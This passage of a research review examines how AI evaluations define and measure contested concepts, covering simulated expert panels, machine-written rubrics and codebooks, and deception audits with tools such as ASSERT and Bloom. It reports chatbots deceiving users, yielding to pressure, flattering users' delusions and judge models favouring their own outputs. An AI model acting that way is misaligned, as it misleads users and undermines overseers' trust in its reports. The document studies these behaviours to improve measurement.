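One of the mismatches exposed an ambiguous question. Lorenz and Fritz had asked how much money a successful ransomware attack would bring in. Most of the personas multiplied the typical payment by the chance that a victim pays, but the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. The researchers found the misreading in the personas' written reasons, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median. A team could look for ambiguous slot values in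 a concept spec the same way, by having several models apply a value and explain how they read it.

These successes all involve predicting an answer that experts had given or that researchers could check. Experts who define a contested concept have to resolve disagreements, and a simulation performed much worse at this. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used records from two education experts who labelled what tutors said to students, for instance as giving a hint or praising effort. The experts first labelled 825 utterances separately, disagreeing on 336, and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

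He and colleagues recreated those 336 discussions with pairs of GPT-4o agents. Each agent started with one expert's original label, and the pair debated for up to ten rounds. In one version, the agents also had personas based on the experts' doctoral theses. The agents reached the experts' actual decision in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without. If the experts had always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have done about as well.

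Some of the failures were debates that never reached agreement, which He and colleagues counted as wrong. Leaving these out raises the figures only to about 53% and 59%. The two versions differ by about 15 cases, which is weak evidence that personas made the debates worse, but there is no sign that they helped. A doctoral thesis may also be a poor guide to how someone labels a tutor's remark.

The researchers then had the two personas label all 825 utterances without seeing the experts' labels. The personas disagreed on only 110, about a third as many as the real experts did, so many of the cases that the experts needed to discuss never came up for discussion. Each persona matched the experts' final decisions roughly 40% of the time, and holding a debate over the 110 disagreements brought no improvement over the better persona working alone.

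GPT-4o is an older model, so a current one might do better on this task. But a stronger model might pick the right label more often and still not produce the disagreements that help human experts learn where a definition is unclear.

### Why personas on one model think alike

A persona is a short set of instructions that changes the role a model plays but not what it learned in training. Eleven personas on o3 therefore share the same knowledge, gaps and standards for a good answer, whereas a real lawyer and sociolinguist have read different books and made different mistakes.

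He et al. measured the effect by having four models label the 825 utterances as the first expert, as the second expert and with no persona. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.68 to 0.90 when the same model played different roles, but only 0.48 to 0.64 when different models played the same role. They therefore then used models from several companies, instead of several personas, to look for unclear rules in the experts' codebook.

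Lorenz and Fritz found the same pattern in estimates of ransomware risk. First-round answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the personas received a summary of the group's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models barely changed. Varied biographies also made little difference in the malware study, where replacing five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the panels' estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

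Using several companies' models helps, but these models also resemble one another. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) describes two studies of this similarity. Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported an "Artificial Hivemind" in which each model repeated itself on open-ended prompts and different models gave strikingly similar answers. Wenger and Kenett (2026) found that models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's. Patel and colleagues suggest that the causes include overlapping web training data, similar designs, and similar methods for refining models after initial training.

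Patel and colleagues studied "reasonableness", the standard courts use to decide, for instance, whether a shop cleaned up a spill quickly enough. It is a contested concept, but people can answer questions about it with a number. The researchers asked 26 models 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and compared the answers with those of 500 people. About half of these people gave a reasonable amount and half an ideal one.

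The models' typical answers were often close to people's. For the length of a police traffic stop, the median was 15 minutes for models and 12 for people. But the models' answers usually varied less, even though the models came from six companies. On the landlord question, for example, most models gave the same answer, 24 hours. Patel and colleagues list the typical distance from the median for 22 questions, and by that measure the models' answers varied less than people's on 13, as much on four and more on five.

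The models' answers also differed systematically from people's. People thought it reasonable for the government to detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, compared with 90 days in the models' answers. People wanted a car manufacturer to spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, compared with 5% in the models' answers. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. If a definition of harm had the same slant, adding more personas might only make it look more widely shared.

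However, Patel and colleagues did not test personas, which clearly help for some purposes. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared book reviews by people with reviews by five small models. They grouped similar sentences to find the points reviewers make, such as a complaint about a book's ending. They then grouped the reviews by their mix of points and called these groups perspectives.

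With an ordinary prompt, a small version of Gemini 2.5 made 72% of the points in the human reviews. When each review came from a different persona, it made 98%. But its coverage of whole perspectives rose only from 29% to 34%, while a separate set of human reviews covered 98%. Personas raised GPT-4.1 mini's coverage of perspectives more, from 36% to 50%, but this was still far below the human reviews' coverage. Some of the gap may come from differences in review length, because the method counts how often each point appears. Still, a set of personas can evidently make almost all the points that human reviewers make without reproducing their range of perspectives.

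This is fairly encouraging for the multi-agent systematiser, because its simulated discussion only has to collect phenomena. Each phenomenon has to come up only once to be listed, and a person can delete the irrelevant ones. The risk comes later, when the moderator and the synthesiser shorten the list. Majer and colleagues found that models mention rarer points less often than people do, so a point that matters to a small group may come up once and then be cut. A team could reduce this risk by running the panel on several companies' models and keeping every proposal until a person has reviewed it.

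The case for using simulation to list phenomena is still indirect. Reviewing books is a different task from defining harm, and none of these studies gave the same contested concept to both a simulated panel and a real one to compare what each missed.

### Having a say

Suppose a simulated panel predicted exactly what people in Kerala would say about pictures of their racing boats. A company could then write the same rubric without talking to them, and get the same measurements. But nobody from Kerala would have had the chance to question the rubric, object to its use or change their mind. Legitimacy depends partly on those chances, so accurate predictions alone can't make the rubric legitimate.

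Real workshops provide only some of this legitimacy. In both studies, the researchers kept the final decision. Nguyen and colleagues say they involved people to improve a definition, not to hand over authority. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as one-time consultation, which they warn can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay participants too little. A company that invites ten people to a workshop and ignores them gains little more legitimacy than one that simulates them.

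The practical objection to workshops is that developers release models to thousands of communities and can't hold workshops with each of them about every concept. Johnson and colleagues accept this and suggest that a model write the first rubric and community members check it. If the members find serious errors, as they would have for the braille notetaker, the team can organise full workshops.

The order of such a check matters because people in the erasure workshops tended to approve a finished definition once they saw it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend at least three activities: asking people about their own experiences, having them label difficult examples, and only then showing them the definition. They also advise asking directly what is missing. The fees can be low. The 23 participants received $75 each, or $1,725 in total, though recruiting them and analysing the transcripts took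 substantial additional work.

If a team can't manage even this, a simulated community advocate might still identify a group or a form of harm that the draft omits. But the team should describe that step as a search for omissions, not as consultation with the people concerned.

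## Do machine-written scoring criteria work as well as human ones?

Nobody appears to have tested whether concept specs help people or models label text more accurately. The closest evidence comes from rubrics, which judge models use to score answers, and codebooks, which annotators use to label text. Researchers have compared the resulting scores and labels with human decisions. This evidence only partly applies to specs, because most of the rubrics describe what makes an answer good, whereas a spec describes what makes a text count as hateful or empathetic. Many of the rubrics also cover subjects such as medicine and coding, where experts probably agree more than people do about hate.

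### Imitating physicians' rubrics

In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Each criterion adds points for something a good reply does or subtracts points for something it should avoid. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, could write similar rubrics from the conversation alone.

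In one conversation, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives 10 points for advising her to arrange emergency transport with the staff, and 7 for explaining what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first. It deducts 10 points for suggesting manoeuvres that someone in labour can't perform on herself. The model's zero-shot rubric also rewards advice to transfer and a list of warning signs, but it doesn't mention the cord or working with the staff.

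The model's rubric also assigns points incorrectly. The judge model adds up the points for every criterion a reply meets, so a criterion with negative points has to describe a fault. But all five of the rubric's negative criteria describe good behaviour. One takes 5 points from any reply that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications" without professional care. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a reply that met all ten would score zero. To earn the full 17, a reply would have to recommend a transfer while downplaying the urgency. If this mistake was common, it would help explain why replies written by physicians averaged −0.035 under the zero-shot rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

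Dhole then had a program find 20 similar conversations and gave the model the physicians' rubrics for those. At one similarity threshold, the model missed 41.2% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56.4%, and 41.6% of its own criteria matched nothing in the physicians' rubric, down from 55.7%. In the new rubric for the woman in labour, only one of the five negative criteria was still backwards. However, the rubrics became more repetitive. The one for the woman in labour rewards advice to transfer and also penalises a failure to give it, so the same advice counts twice.

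Dhole also tried fine-tuning the model to reproduce physicians' rubrics, and using reinforcement learning to reward it partly for writing rubrics similar to theirs. The last column below shows the rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics. A value of 1 means that both sets of scores put the replies in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

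| How the model wrote its rubrics | Word overlap with physicians' rubrics | Similarity of meaning | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| 20 random examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| 20 retrieved examples | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Reinforcement learning made the rubrics more similar to the physicians' in both wording and meaning, yet the scores agreed less than they did with no examples. This is probably because both similarity measures match criteria one at a time, so they can miss errors in the points and repeated criteria. A concept spec could also closely resemble an expert's definition and still produce different labels, so a team has to compare the labels as well.

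Retrieval worked best, but it depended on rubrics that physicians had already written. A systematiser could similarly reuse human work by searching for existing codebooks on related concepts, which might help it more than a general literature review.

### When a rubric makes a judge worse

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked judge models to pick the better answer in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge model also wrote its own rubrics.

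| Rubric | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written after seeing eight sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Written from samples, then refined | 73.3% | 64.8% |

Both models did worse than random guessing when they used rubrics written from the question alone. Shen and colleagues attribute this to criteria that are too general, overlap, or favour the wrong answer. To refine the rubrics, they split any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, because it does little to distinguish between them. They also remove duplicates and criteria that favour a weaker model's answers, and give overlapping criteria less weight.

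Other researchers have not found such a large drop. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on 1,147 pairs of answers, and all seven did better with their own rubrics than with none, by between 1.6 and 19 points. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on the same pairs and found that average accuracy was almost the same without rubrics (57.4%) as with the judges' own (57.3%). So a quickly written rubric may help or hurt, depending on the judge and the task.

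Human rubrics worked much better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the judges scored 73.4% to 85.3% with rubrics written by people and 46.7% to 60.4% with their own. Neither the judges nor the human annotators had seen the answers when they wrote their rubrics, so seeing the answers can't explain the gap. The annotators seem to have been better at working out what each question required. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge using it preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

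More computation did not close the gap with human-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and repeated rounds of revision lowered it slightly. The multi-agent systematiser may have the same problem, since it also relies on a model to criticise and revise its own drafts. But Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

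### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of rubrics into a list called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy). The examples below apply it to an imaginary rubric for empathetic replies.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The reply is warm", with no description of warmth |
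| Ungrounded verification | "The reply gives the right helpline number", without stating the number |
| Several requirements in one criterion | "The reply names the user's emotion and offers practical help" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about replies that misread the user's emotion |
| Misalignment | "The reply has no spelling mistakes" |
| Rigidity | "The reply contains the words 'I'm sorry'" |
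| Redundancy | One criterion rewards naming the emotion and another penalises not naming it |
| Hackability | A point for each supportive phrase, so padding raises the score |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Politeness counts for more than recognising grief |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, has a version of the list that includes "low signal", which is when a rubric gives nearly equal scores to answers of clearly different quality. The last fault in the table would apply only to a scoring rule that a team added to a concept spec, but the other eight can occur in the spec itself. For instance, omitting identity erasure is a case of missing criteria.

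Aich and colleagues tested whether a program could detect these faults. They made 720 damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics, giving each copy one known type of fault, and measured properties such as the relevance of each criterion to the task. A simple classifier used the changes in these measurements to identify which of eight faults a copy had, and it was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly, was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised an undamaged rubric as sound only 18% of the time.

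The classifier had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with a faultless original, which a team with a new spec doesn't have. The measurements can also be misleading. Merging several criteria into one is a fault, but when Aich and colleagues did this, the rubrics scored higher on relevance.

They also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. But the "expert panel" that judged which criteria were essential was five personas running on GPT-5.5. So the result shows that GPT-5.5 disagreed with the rubrics' writers about priorities, and either could have been right.

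### Testing drafts against answers

Some newer methods do much better than a single prompt, mainly because they test each draft rubric on actual answers. For example, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that works with any language model and needs no human preference labels. The pipeline drafts five rubrics, tries every criterion on sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger one's. If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet a criterion, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. The pipeline keeps the rubric with the highest average difference.

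The pipeline then checks the rubric for gaps. In one step, a model writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might fail to catch. In another, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric looks for anything missing. The pipeline adds criteria to address the problems found, then removes criteria that favour the weaker model or that an evasive answer could meet.

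Tkachenko and colleagues used the finished rubrics to rank answers from eight other models and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the next-best method, by Shen and colleagues. Single-draft rubrics averaged 0.359. A small model trained with the finished rubrics also scored 4.5% higher on physicians' criteria than one trained with rubrics from Shen and colleagues' method.

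A correlation of 0.428 still leaves many answers in a different order. How much this matters is hard to judge without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree. The pipeline also had some human help on two of the four benchmarks, where it received experts' reasoning or sample answers. Its accuracy on the RubricBench pairs was only 59.8%, half a point above the next-best method, a difference well within the margin of error. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics.

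Sun and colleagues came much closer to human performance on those pairs, with 82.8% accuracy against 83.1% for human rubrics. Their method extracts criteria from about 36,600 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the one they preferred, then learns which criteria matter for which kinds of question. The preferences came from a dataset that RubricBench also draws on, although Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text.

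The totals were nearly equal, but the two sets of rubrics led to different judgements about which answer was correct in 26.8% of pairs. On safety questions, the human rubrics were clearly better, at 92.5% compared with 83.8%. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the machine-written rubrics scored a neat list of suggestions higher than the rewritten statement.

Another method is to look for loopholes in a rubric before anyone uses it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write an answer that meets every criterion but is still seriously flawed. For example, a rubric that only checks for the capital of France would pass an answer that says "Paris" but places France in Asia. Another model then repairs the rubric, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. Average accuracy over nine sets of answer pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1%.

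A team could test a spec in a similar way, by having a model write harmless text that fits a hateful pattern or hateful text that fits none. But someone would have to decide whether the text was hateful. People disagree about that, so it is harder to check than a factual error that a model can often recognise, such as placing France in Asia. Comparing a strong model with a weak one wouldn't resolve this, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily write less demeaning text.

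### Revising a codebook from disputed cases

The experiment most similar to writing a concept spec comes from the same study as the simulated debates between education experts. In January 2026, two experts finished an early codebook for labelling what tutors say in online mathematics lessons. Each remark could receive one of 29 labels or none. Over the next six months, the experts labelled another 4,032 remarks, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. He and colleagues then tested whether models could have improved the early version faster.

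Six models from different companies used the early codebook to label 6,595 new remarks. He and colleagues measured how much the models disagreed about each remark, because strong disagreement might point to an ambiguous or missing rule. On their scale, 0 means that all six models chose the same label, 1 means that they chose six different ones, and an even split between two labels scores 0.39.

GPT-5.6 Sol used the disputed remarks to revise the codebook. In one version it worked alone, and in another it proposed changes for the experts to check and edit. In a third, it wrote questions for the experts about unclear rules, such as what separates two similar labels, and revised the codebook from their answers. In the last version, without seeing the models' labels, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and gave reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol turned these 120 decisions into new entries for the 24 labels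 the experts had used.

The same six models then applied each codebook to the 4,032 remarks from the experts' project. Accuracy is how often the models' combined label matched the experts' label, averaged over eight ways of combining the six labels.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Model revises it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts check and edit the model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
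| Model revises it from experts' answers to questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Model revises it from experts' labels and reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revise it themselves over six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

Accuracy after checking depended on whether the labels the experts had not reviewed kept their early entries or received the model's new ones. The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, including all the labelling.

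He and colleagues suggest that a model working alone can find where the boundary between two labels is unclear but can only guess which side the experts would choose. Suppose a tutor says, "Nearly! What if you divide both sides by three?" Half the models might label this as encouragement and half as a hint. A revised criterion that favours either label may be clear and consistent but wrong. If an expert chooses "hint" and explains that the question directs the student's next step, the model can apply that rule to other remarks.

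The results fit this explanation. Labelling with reasons helped most on the ten labels that had caused the most disagreement. The score for those labels, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.295 to 0.568. The experts' six-month version reached 0.429.

Having experts check the model's changes achieved almost nothing, which matters because Agarwal and colleagues and Fogliato and colleagues expect people to inspect and edit a model's draft. The comparison wasn't quite equal, since the experts spent less than a third as long checking as labelling and reviewed only 12 labels. Still, the result fits the erasure workshops, where people tended to approve a finished definition. A team with a few hours of expert time may do better to have the experts decide hard cases before they see any proposed wording.

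The experiment doesn't show that three hours of work can replace six months, because the same two experts supplied the test labels and had finished the whole project before they tried the faster methods. When they explained their decisions, they could draw on what they had learned from the 4,032 remarks. A new team would lack that experience, so its first explanations might be less clear or less consistent. The experts had also practised with the other two methods before they labelled and explained the disputed remarks.

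The six-month codebook may have been at a disadvantage too. The experts wrote it for people, but only models applied it in the test. The experts also never changed a label once they had agreed on it, so some of the test labels may reflect rules they later revised.

Even the best codebook's labels differed from the experts' on about a third of the remarks. Matching these experts would be enough only if the aim were to reproduce their judgement. When a concept is contested, two other experts might defensibly label the same cases differently, and the same method would then produce a different codebook.

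### Criteria that change once people see outputs

People often find out what they mean by a criterion only when they try to apply it. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues had people refine their evaluation criteria while grading a language model's outputs. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators tend to add, split and revise criteria as they see more outputs, which is called criteria drift. Similarly, the tutoring experts started with a codebook that explained every label but often had few examples of borderline cases, and they added more as they came across them.

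Both systematisers that Agarwal and colleagues tested write a definition before anyone has looked at the outputs it will be applied to. Their specs are therefore predictions about which forms of a concept will occur and which distinctions will be difficult. RubricBench's annotators wrote good criteria without seeing any answers, but each rubric had to cover only one question. A spec for hate-based rhetoric has to cover whatever a chatbot might say in response to any question.

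A team could reduce this problem by trying the draft definition on a small set of outputs, revising it, and finalizing the wording before measuring a new set. If the definition changes later, the team has to relabel the earlier outputs. Otherwise, an apparent rise in demeaning text might only reflect a broader definition.

A team may have a good reason to change a definition, such as an output that reveals a form of demeaning text nobody had considered. But it might also drop a pattern because it makes the team's chatbot look bad, or switch to a more convenient target, as the data scientist studying diabetes did. If the team records each change and the outputs that prompted it, others can judge whether the change was justified.

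## How much does the reported result depend on choices after the definition?

After a team settles the wording of a definition, it still has to choose which conversations to test, who plays the user, which model judges the replies and how much evidence counts as a violation. Fogliato and colleagues built ASSERT, the Microsoft auditing tool, to put those choices in writing. They then varied the choices in an audit of conversational deception while keeping the definition fixed. Changing only the judge raised one chatbot's score from 80% to 95%.

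### From a concern to a percentage

An ASSERT audit starts with a plain description of a behaviour and of the application, such as a general-purpose chatbot. A language model drafts patterns of the behaviour and marks each as problematic or acceptable, and people edit the draft. In Fogliato and colleagues' final version, a chatbot deceives if it makes a material claim that conflicts with the facts supplied for the scenario, or if it claims more certainty or support than those facts allow. A claim is material if correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands or decides.

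They considered limiting deception to deliberate falsehoods, but a transcript doesn't reveal intent. They also rejected counting only plainly false statements, because a chatbot can mislead someone by saying "The plan is approved" without mentioning that the approval depends on a safety review.

The pipeline then turns the patterns into a rubric, adding a description of the evidence a judge must see before marking a violation. Six of the ten criteria describe things the chatbot should never do, such as inventing a source or endorsing a user's claim when the facts don't support it. The other four describe things it should do when the conversation calls for them, such as admitting uncertainty.

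The team combined each of the six unwanted behaviours with each of four situations: the user relies on the answer for a decision, states something false, challenges a contradiction, or asks for an official account. Grok-4.3 wrote five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, giving 120 test cases. It also played the user for up to six turns, with GPT-5.5 as the chatbot under test.

GPT-5.5 was also the judge. For each transcript, it first decided which criteria applied. The criterion about accurate self-description, for example, applies only if the chatbot says something about its own actions or abilities. It then passed or failed the chatbot on each of these criteria and gave a short reason. A single failure fails the whole transcript, and a later correction doesn't undo an earlier misrepresentation. The reported rate, 82% in this baseline run, is the share of transcripts that pass, excluding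 those where no criterion applies.

### What the specification records

ASSERT ties the rate to a measurement specification, which states what the team measured and which instruments it used. The first four rows below are the elements of the measurement task. They correspond to the concept, instances, population and amount in Chouldechova and colleagues' template.

| Item | Setting in the deception audit |
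|---|---|
| Systematised concept | Material misrepresentation in conversation |
| Instance type | A whole conversation of up to six turns |
| Population of interest | The conversations that this test design, simulated user and chatbot produce |
| Estimand, the quantity to estimate | The expected share of those conversations that comply |
| Drafting model | GPT-5.5, without web search |
| Test design | Six behaviours, four situations and five scenarios for each combination |
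| Scenario writer and simulated user | Grok-4.3 |
| System under test | GPT-5.5 |
| Judge | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort |

As the population row shows, the 82% covers only scenarios designed to tempt the chatbot into deception, so it doesn't imply that GPT-5.5 misleads 18% of its ordinary users. To estimate that rate, a team would need a sample of ordinary conversations, or an argument connecting the artificial scenarios to ordinary use. More scenarios of the same kind would only make the 82% estimate more precise.

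To repeat the audit, another team would need both the configuration file, which has GPT-5.5 draft ten categories, and the separate file where ASSERT stores the criteria that people edited. ASSERT also saves the output of each stage, so researchers can give the same transcripts to several judges.

### A similar pipeline with a looser definition

Bloom, Anthropic's tool for testing model behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), also starts from a written description. Researchers put the description in a configuration file called a seed, along with any example transcripts, the choice of models and settings such as conversation length. Bloom then runs four stages. In "understanding", an agent explains the behaviour in more detail. In "ideation", it writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. In "rollout", an agent plays the user and simulates any software tools. In "judgment",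 a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the headline figure is usually the share that score 7 or more.

Bloom starts from a less detailed definition than ASSERT does. Its description of "delusional sycophancy", for example, is one sentence about an AI that "mirrors or validates and exacerbates" a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality. An agent then works out the details. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to check sample scenarios before a large run, but Bloom doesn't require anyone to approve a list of patterns at any stage.

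The developers' validation results are good. On 40 transcripts that people had scored by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had the next highest, 0.75. The developers had refined the judging prompts by looking at these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

In another test, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or growing more enthusiastic with every turn. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from ordinary ones on nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. But the altered models received the same description of each behaviour as Bloom did. The test therefore shows that Bloom can find a behaviour as described, but Bloom could have passed even if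 the description was poor.

Bloom's results also depend on its settings. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point on growing enthusiasm, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. Gupta and colleagues also ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work. Agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied conversation length, and only 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased in nearly every setting, so that finding is much more secure than the order of the other three.

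### One definition, many rates

Fogliato and colleagues first repeated parts of the audit without changing any settings, to see how much the deception rate varies by chance. They then changed the simulated user, the judge and the standard of evidence.

| Change from the baseline | Rate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| The same judge rereads the same transcripts five times | 81% to 83% |
| Three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios | 82% to 87% |
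| GPT-5.5 plays the user | Above 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 judges the same transcripts | 80% |
| Grok-4.3 judges the same transcripts | 95% |
| The judge flags any plausible evidence | About 80% |
| The judge flags only clear, direct evidence | Above 90% |

Three new sets of conversations give only a rough idea of chance variation, but they suggest that a difference of five points could easily be noise. The higher rate with GPT-5.5 as the user is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have behaved better or GPT-5.5 may have given it fewer opportunities to deceive.

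Two judges can also report nearly the same rate of deception while marking different transcripts as deceptive. The rates from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were two points apart, but of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them failed, they both failed only 10. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only about 0.30. Opus more often failed transcripts for mild concessions under pressure, and GPT-5.5 for literal factual errors. When asked for one overall verdict instead of ten separate ones, each judge passed 84% of the transcripts, but they still disagreed on 20 of the 120.

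Fogliato and colleagues treat the standard of evidence as part of the instrument, though it is close to being part of the definition. Telling a judge to resolve every borderline case in the chatbot's favour narrows what counts as deception in practice, even if the wording of the criteria stays the same.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between products. The researchers tested two more chatbots with the same scenarios and simulated user, and had all three models judge every transcript.

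| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The ranking of the three chatbots depends on which model judges them. GPT-5.5 and Opus each rank themselves first and the other second. Opus failed only 4 of its own 120 transcripts, while GPT-5.5 failed 43 of the same transcripts. This could mean that each model favours its own style, or that it applies the same idea of honesty when it writes and when it judges. With Grok as judge, GPT-5.5 comes last, although only four points separate the three chatbots.

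The choice of judge even changed which weakness looked worst. All three chatbots scored worst on false assertions when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on giving in to pressure over several turns when Grok was. A developer who relied on one judge might spend months fixing a weakness that another judge would rate as minor.

A company might also pick the judge that gives the result it wants. If its policy required 90% compliance before release, GPT-5.5 would fail if it judged itself and pass if Grok judged it. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe a similar danger in economics. AI makes measurement so easy that researchers can choose among many plausible measures of one concept, and those measures may support different conclusions. They compare this to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists try thousands of statistical models and forced them to ask what should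 constrain the choice.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a gap between two systems should probably not decide anything if reasonable alternative settings shift the result by more than that gap. By that standard, the audit can't rank GPT-5.5 against Opus. The case that GPT-5.5 deceives less than Grok is stronger, since GPT-5.5 led by 32 points with one judge and 13 with another, though the third judge scored them almost the same.

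Other concepts were sensitive to different choices. For responses to people in crisis, the rate differed by more than 30 points between the worst-case way of eliciting replies and a more natural mixture. For guessing users' sensitive attributes, no change moved the overall rate by more than about six points. A team therefore has to repeat these checks for each concept it measures.

### More criteria, more failures

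ASSERT fails a transcript if it violates any applicable criterion, so a team can lower a chatbot's score just by dividing the definition more finely. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a violation of each criterion in 2% of honest conversations, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that an honest conversation passes k criteria is 0.98 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that it wrongly fails is:

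1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

With five criteria, this is 1 − 0.904, or about 10%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.817, or about 18%, so a chatbot that never deceived anyone would score 82%, the same as the audit's baseline. The match is a coincidence, since nobody measured the judge's false-alarm rate and the ten criteria rarely all apply at once. But it shows that even a small error rate in the judge could produce such a figure.

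The worst plausible case for honest chatbots is that the judge's mistakes on different criteria are independent. If the mistakes all fell on the same few confusing transcripts, the overall false-alarm rate could stay at 2% no matter how many criteria there were. The actual rate probably lies between these two cases. Fogliato and colleagues present the formula as a simple model and have not fitted it to their own judge.

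The same arithmetic applies to concept specs. If a team counted a text as hateful whenever it matched any pattern, a 2% false-alarm rate per pattern would wrongly mark about 6% of harmless texts under the zero-shot systematiser's three patterns and 13% under the multi-agent systematiser's seven. The second definition would therefore produce a higher measured rate of hate even in a collection that contained none.

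A different scoring rule can reduce false alarms but miss some deception. If a transcript failed only when it violated at least three of five criteria, and each criterion was misjudged independently 2% of the time, fewer than one honest transcript in 10,000 would wrongly fail. But a chatbot that invented a source and did nothing else wrong would pass. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which also requires an output to pass every check, separately reports how many correct outputs pass and how many flawed ones fail. Someone has to decide which outputs are flawed before these figures can be calculated, but a team could then use them to tell whether a new criterion catches more deception or only produces more false alarms.

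### Does the judge follow the written definition?

Besides construct validity, Dell and Rambachan discuss observational validity, or whether a procedure carries out the written definition. A judge model may have learned an everyday sense of "deceptive" or "demeaning" in training and keep using it even when the rubric defines the word differently.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions in three political science codebooks to test whether models follow the definitions or the usual meanings of the labels. For example, if the definition of a march is attached to the label "rally", a model that follows the codebook should label a report of a march as "rally", while a model that relies on the label's usual meaning will choose "march". On protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the shuffled definitions 11% of the time and kept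 to the original labels 56% of the time. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. In the remaining cases it gave some other answer. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, never followed the shuffled definitions in a smaller test on manifestos.

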